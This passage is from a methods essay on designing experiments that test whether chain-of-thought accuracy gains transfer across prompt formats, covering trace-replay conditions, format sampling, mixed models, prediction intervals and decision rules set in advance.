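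The experiment must give the saved traces back to the model token for token, under the prompt that produced them. Wang and Reid checked whether a model would have begun a supplied trace the same way. The model rejected the first token of all 335 verbose rewrites, even when it had written the rewrite itself under a different prompt.

Two further checks come from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which describes a method for measuring small changes in model output. The first is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model under the same condition and should find no difference. Here, it could compare two sets of the model's own traces. The second is a positive control, a change with a known effect that the analysis should detect, such as supplying a correct subtotal.

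### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What it isolates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Own trace − direct | The whole gain | Every cause |
| Own trace − own trace without statement | The effect of reading a stated answer | Whether the last calculation gives the answer away too |
| Own trace without statement − another question's trace | Content about this question | Which content matters, and whether the other trace misled the model |
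| Another question's trace − filler | The style of reasoning text | Whether the style helps or the foreign content hurts |
| Filler − direct | Extra tokens | Whether the model works on the question there, or the filler acts as a cue |
| Original step − resampled step | The chosen step, compared with the model's likely alternatives | Steps that the model almost always writes |

With an open-weight model, the laboratory can block the filler tokens from attending to the question, which would resolve most of the uncertainty left by the filler comparison. Scoring could separately cause a gain. The laboratory can measure this by calculating each gain twice, once from the original scores and once after independently checking the answers.

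The four comparisons in the middle of the table add up to the whole gain. In an invented example, two formats each gain 12 points.

| Accuracy, in percent | Format 1 | Format 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 58 | 55 |
| Filler | 59 | 63 |
| Another question's trace | 57 | 64 |
| Own trace without statement | 68 | 65 |
| Own trace | 70 | 67 |

In Format 1, content about the question adds 11 points (68 − 57). In Format 4, it adds only 1 point, while filler alone adds 8. The total gain is the same in both formats but has different causes. The parts add up exactly to the total, but the size of each part depends on the order in which the experimenter removes them. For example, removing the statement from a trace that is already useless would show no effect.

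### Defining a population of formats

A laboratory can't test every format, so it must define a population of formats and sample from it at random. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives a procedure for studies that use language models as raters, for example to judge how appropriate language learners' written requests are. The researcher fixes the task first, then varies only features that shouldn't matter to it, and has two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent. A wording that adds a criterion is a different test, and near-identical wordings make the results look less variable than they are.

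*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a stricter rule. It counts wordings as variants of one prompt only if they have the same answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method, and it treats switching between direct answers and chain-of-thought as a separate factor in the design. That rule suits someone who wants one precise score, but a study of transfer has to vary the answer format and the number of worked examples because they may change the gain. The laboratory can do this by dividing the population into groups, such as no examples with a boxed answer or four examples with JSON, and drawing wordings at random within each.

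Another reason to use separate groups for different numbers of examples is that the gain may vary less among formats with examples than among formats without them. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open models and found that worked examples made them considerably less sensitive to small prompt changes.

The choice of prompt population can largely decide the result. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed benchmark prompts in ways that kept the correct answer and all the information needed to reach it. A language model and human annotators checked samples, and 99.8% of the judged cases had kept all the crucial information. Averaged over six benchmarks, the most harmful typo or spacing change lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 9.4 points, depending on the model. The most harmful paraphrase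 lowered accuracy by about a point or less for seven of the eight models. A laboratory that samples only tidy paraphrases will therefore probably see more stable results than one that includes typing errors. An experiment testing whether a gain will hold up with real users should include those errors.

Some formats don't belong in any reasonable population of prompt formats. Messing tested four prompts on MMLU, with accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of its replies were cut off. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance in the average score from 2.7% to 70%.

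Experimenters need to check the scoring program in every format and condition before any analysis. Karmakar and Chatterjee found a scoring error in their own tests. On a set of science questions, five models averaged 79.6% with ordinary prompts and 14.2% when asked to think step by step. The program accepted an answer only if the reply or its last line began with the right letter. When they searched the same replies for phrases such as "Final answer", the step-by-step average rose to 75.5%. When they made the models add a single letter at the end, it was 80.8%.

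### How many formats, and which to hold back

Kishore recommends six to ten checked wordings, because estimates of variance from fewer are very imprecise. In that tutorial's simulated data, the variance between four prompts was estimated at 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. It makes sense to use more in a study of transfer, where the variation between formats is the main result and not just a source of error. A reasonable plan is to draw 30 formats at random, analyse 20 and hold back 10.

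The held-back formats are for a final test. Someone outside the analysis should keep them, and nobody should run them until the laboratory has written down its predictions. Otherwise, the researchers may adjust the scoring, the output limit or the list of eligible formats until the results look stable.

If 30 formats are too many for a pilot study, a laboratory can test each question in only some of them. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduces a method that shares information across prompts and questions to estimate how accuracy varies over 100 templates on MMLU, using about as much compute as running two. The final test should still measure each held-back format in full, because it needs to detect formats that give surprising results.

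### The statistical model

Let i be a question, f a format and t a trace condition. Within one task family, the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and

score(i, f, t) = μ + Q(i) + F(f) + T(t) + QF(i, f) + QT(i, t) + FT(f, t) + error

Here μ is the overall average, Q is how easy the question is, F is how much the format helps or hurts in general, and T is the effect of the trace condition. The three paired terms are interactions. QT allows a trace to help more on some questions than on others, and FT allows it to help more in some formats. Averaged over questions,

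gain in format f = [T(own) − T(direct)] + [FT(f, own) − FT(f, direct)]

The general effect of the format, F, no longer appears. Transfer depends on the second bracketed term, whose standard deviation across formats, τ, measures how much the gain varies.

In this model, the laboratory treats questions and formats as random effects, that is, as samples from larger populations. It treats task families and trace conditions as fixed because it chose them deliberately. Results from three families can't support a prediction about a fourth. NIST's *New Report*, from the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of such questions. The intervals for the wider population are larger because they account for chance in which questions the benchmark includes.

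NIST's model is a generalized linear mixed model, which usually works with log-odds instead of percentages when answers are scored right or wrong. This keeps predictions between 0% and 100%, but equal gains in log-odds can be different gains in percentage points. An increase of one unit in log-odds raises accuracy from 50% to 73%, but from 90% to only 96%. A laboratory that uses log-odds should convert the results back to percentage points before it judges whether the benefit transfers.

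### Pairing, clustering and sample size

Because every question appears in every condition, the experimenter can subtract the scores question by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the average difference as

standard error = √(variance of the differences / number of questions)

Suppose a model answers 240 of 400 questions correctly without a trace and 280 with one, because the trace corrects 80 answers and spoils 40. The gain is 10 points. The per-question differences have a variance of 120/400 − 0.1² = 0.29, so the standard error is 2.7 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 3.4 points.

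Sampling several answers to each question and averaging their scores reduces the noise further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models and found that random variation in their answers usually adds more noise to the difference in scores than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model that scores 50% needs a difference of 11 points for statistical significance without pairing and 8 with it. With both pairing and averaging, 2–4 points are enough. Repeated answers also help separate random variation from variation due to the prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they could only put an upper limit on the variation due to the prompt. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to get steadier answers, because that changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between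 questions.

Answers to the same question in different formats are not independent, so the analysis should resample whole questions when it calculates intervals, as Wang and Reid did. If several questions come from one passage or one template, the analysis should resample the whole group. Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error on one reading test a third of what it should have been.

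More questions can't make up for too few formats. Adapting Messing's formula to the gain,

variance of the average gain = τ²/F + ω²/N + ε²/(F × N)

where F is now the number of formats, N is the number of questions, ω measures how much the gain varies between questions, and ε covers everything else. If τ is 4 points and there are six formats, the standard error can't fall below 4/√6 ≈ 1.6 points, even with a million questions. Messing shows what happens when researchers ignore this. In a test with language models judging chatbot replies, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons. They had done better at 100, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

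Repeated runs of one format don't help with this either. In Kishore's simulated data, agreement between repeated runs of one model with one prompt was 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 when prompts and models counted as sources of error. Four more runs raised it to 0.78, while using four different prompts once each raised it to 0.84.

A small pilot study can estimate τ, ω and ε to help allocate the budget. The final test must estimate each format's gain fairly precisely. With a variance of 0.29, a standard error of 1.5 points requires about 1,300 questions per format, or fewer if the model answers each one several times. For 30 formats, that is about 39,000 traces per task family. In the added conditions with filler or saved traces, the model generates only short answers.

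### Too many possible tests

Six conditions allow 15 pairwise comparisons. Across 20 formats and three task families, that makes 900 comparisons, of which about 45 would be significant at the 5% level even if nothing had any effect. The laboratory should therefore name its main outcomes in advance. Garcia did this by ranking outcomes before the analysis and labelling later results as exploratory.

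This experiment needs only two outcomes per family, the gain and one comparison that represents its cause. Three families therefore give six tests of whether an average effect exists. Holm's method corrects for multiple testing by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next smallest with 0.05/5 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single test for differences among several models on the same questions. A laboratory could apply this test to the six conditions before comparing pairs. With only two models, the test is equivalent to the paired test. *evalci* (2026) is a software library for paired and clustered comparisons, so a laboratory needn't write its own code.

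### Six gains and a seventh format

Suppose a first run with six formats gives these gains.

| Format | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, in points | 12 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 2 | 10 |

The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 4.05, so the standard error of the mean is 4.05/√6 ≈ 1.65. For six values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.571, from the t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. The confidence interval is

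10 ± 2.571 × 1.65, or about 5.7 to 14.3

This interval is about the average over all formats. It might suggest that reasoning adds at least 5 points in any format, although Format 5 already shows otherwise. For a new format, the relevant range is the prediction interval. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, explain how to calculate it for medical studies whose results differ:

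prediction interval = mean ± multiplier × √(τ² + standard error²)

With τ = 4.05, this gives 10 ± 11.2, or about −1.2 to 21.2. The average gain is clearly positive, but the gain in a seventh format could be zero or twice the average. Siemens and colleagues also suggest reporting the expected share of new cases beyond a useful threshold. Here, the gain should be above 5 points in about 85% of new formats and negative in about 4%.

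More formats would narrow the two intervals by very different amounts. The next table keeps the mean and the standard deviation the same.

| Number of formats | Confidence interval for the mean | Prediction interval for a new format |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.7 to 14.3 | −1.2 to 21.2 |
| 20 | 8.1 to 11.9 | 1.3 to 18.7 |
| 100 | 9.2 to 10.8 | 1.9 to 18.1 |

The confidence interval keeps shrinking, but the prediction interval never gets much narrower than 2 to 18, because the true gain differs between formats.

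The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The six formats are independent random draws from the population.
- The true gains follow a normal distribution.
- Each gain is measured without error.
- The questions represent the task family perfectly.

Measurement error matters least here. If each gain had an independent standard error of 1.5 points, part of the observed spread would be noise, and the prediction interval would run from −0.6 to 20.6. A more serious problem is that all six formats use the same questions. An unusual set of questions could raise or lower all the gains together, and the spread between formats wouldn't reveal it. The full model accounts for this by including variation between questions.

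The normal distribution is the most doubtful assumption. Five gains lie between 10 and 13, and Format 5's is 2, which looks more like two kinds of format than one bell curve. Without Format 5, the mean would be 11.6 and the prediction interval 8.1 to 15.1. A researcher who dropped it as an outlier would report a very stable gain, so the laboratory should exclude a format only under a rule fixed in advance, such as a limit on unreadable answers. To investigate why Format 5 gains so little, the laboratory could use a form of mediation analysis, testing the model in Format 5 with traces it wrote for the same questions in Format 1. If accuracy rises, Format 5 probably makes the model write worse traces, and if it doesn't, the format may interfere with how the model uses them.

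Six formats are also too few for a single prediction interval to be reliable. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, point out that a 95% prediction interval covers 95% of true effects only on average over many experiments. With few studies, most intervals cover nearly all true effects, but some cover far less than 95% of them. The interval also depends on the formula. An older version uses four degrees of freedom for six studies, which would give −2.1 to 22.1.

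### Decision rules fixed in advance

Suppose the laboratory counts gains within 5 points of the average as "about the same gain". It analyses the first 20 formats and records the average gain. If that average isn't clearly above zero, there is no benefit to transfer and the test ends. Otherwise, the laboratory names the largest of the four parts of the gain as the cause to be tested. This will usually be content about the question, measured as the score with the model's own trace, with its statement removed, minus the score with another question's trace.

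The laboratory then runs the 10 held-back formats and applies the same rule to the gain and to the named cause:

- It holds if the prediction interval from the first 20 formats lies within 5 points of the average, and at least nine of the 10 new values do too.
- It fails if three or more of the 10 new values lie outside that range.
- Otherwise, it is undecided.

| Gain | Named cause | Conclusion |
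|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | The gain and its cause both transfer |
| Holds | Fails | Only the gain transfers |
| Fails | Fails | Neither transfers |
| Either one undecided | | The data cannot tell |

If the gain doesn't transfer to other prompt formats but its cause does, the laboratory should look for something that cancels the benefit, such as an output limit that cuts off long traces in some formats.

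The rule for failure is unlikely to be triggered by chance. If 95% of all formats truly have gains in the range, and each measured gain has a standard error of 1.5 points, three or more of the 10 measured gains will fall outside the range about 6% of the time. The rule is less reliable at detecting moderate variation between formats. If the true standard deviation is 4 points, it would report a failure only about 45% of the time, and most other runs would end undecided. Holding back more formats would make this variation easier to detect.

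In the six-format example, the allowed range is 5 to 15 points. The prediction interval extends far beyond that range, so the gain can't pass the test for transfer, but only one of the six values lies outside the range. If the laboratory had no further formats, the result would be inconclusive. A non-significant difference between two formats would not show transfer either, because a small experiment can miss a large difference.

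### Four separate results

A reasoning trace can raise accuracy without being faithful, and two formats with the same accuracy gain can use very different amounts of tokens and time. A single combined score would hide these differences. The next table shows a possible layout for Format 1, with invented figures that assume the model reads a 200-token prompt and writes 50 tokens per second.

| Condition | Accuracy, in percent | Traces that mention a decisive hint, in percent | Tokens read | Tokens written | Waiting time, in seconds |
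|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 58 | – | 200 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Filler | 59 | – | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Own trace | 70 | 35 | 200 | 805 | 16.4 |

The faithfulness column needs a separate run, because adding a hint changes the prompt and could change accuracy. The column covers only cases in which the hint changed the answer, and it measures only whether the trace mentions the hint, so the rest of the trace could still be unfaithful. The laboratory should report the column for each format, since a format that asks for a short justification might produce the same accuracy with less complete traces.

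The experiment should also report tokens and time separately for each format, because an average could hide a format in which the model writes twice as much for the same gain.

### Models that hide or refuse traces

The full design works only where the experimenter controls the reasoning trace. Outside researchers can't switch reasoning off or see the raw trace in the leading commercial models, but they can still choose prompt formats at random and compare low reasoning effort with high. This comparison shows whether the benefit of additional reasoning transfers across formats. It doesn't measure the gain over direct answers, and it can't test any cause whose test requires editing the trace.

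A summary can't replace the full trace because it may leave out intermediate values that the model used, and removing a sentence from the summary doesn't change what the model read. The number of hidden tokens measures only the trace's length.

Some smaller commercial models accept a setting without reasoning, so a researcher can measure the gain in each format and calculate a prediction interval. If the service doesn't allow a prefilled reply, the baseline may contain visible reasoning, so the researcher should check for it in each format. The researcher could paste a trace into the user's message instead, but the model would then read it as someone else's text. To see how much this matters, the researcher could run a null test by asking for visible reasoning, pasting it back unchanged and checking whether accuracy stays the same. If accuracy changes, editing the pasted trace won't reveal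 much about the original.

Results from open-weight models would only partly fill the gap. If an open model and a closed one showed large gains in the same formats and small gains in the same others, that would be only weak evidence of a shared cause, because Formats 1 and 4 in the invented example have equal gains for different reasons. Developers could run all six conditions on their own models and publish the results without releasing the traces.

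Commercial models can change during the experiment. Kishore advises recording version names and access dates and keeping the raw outputs. A laboratory should also run the formats and conditions in random order, so that an update halfway through doesn't look like a difference between formats.
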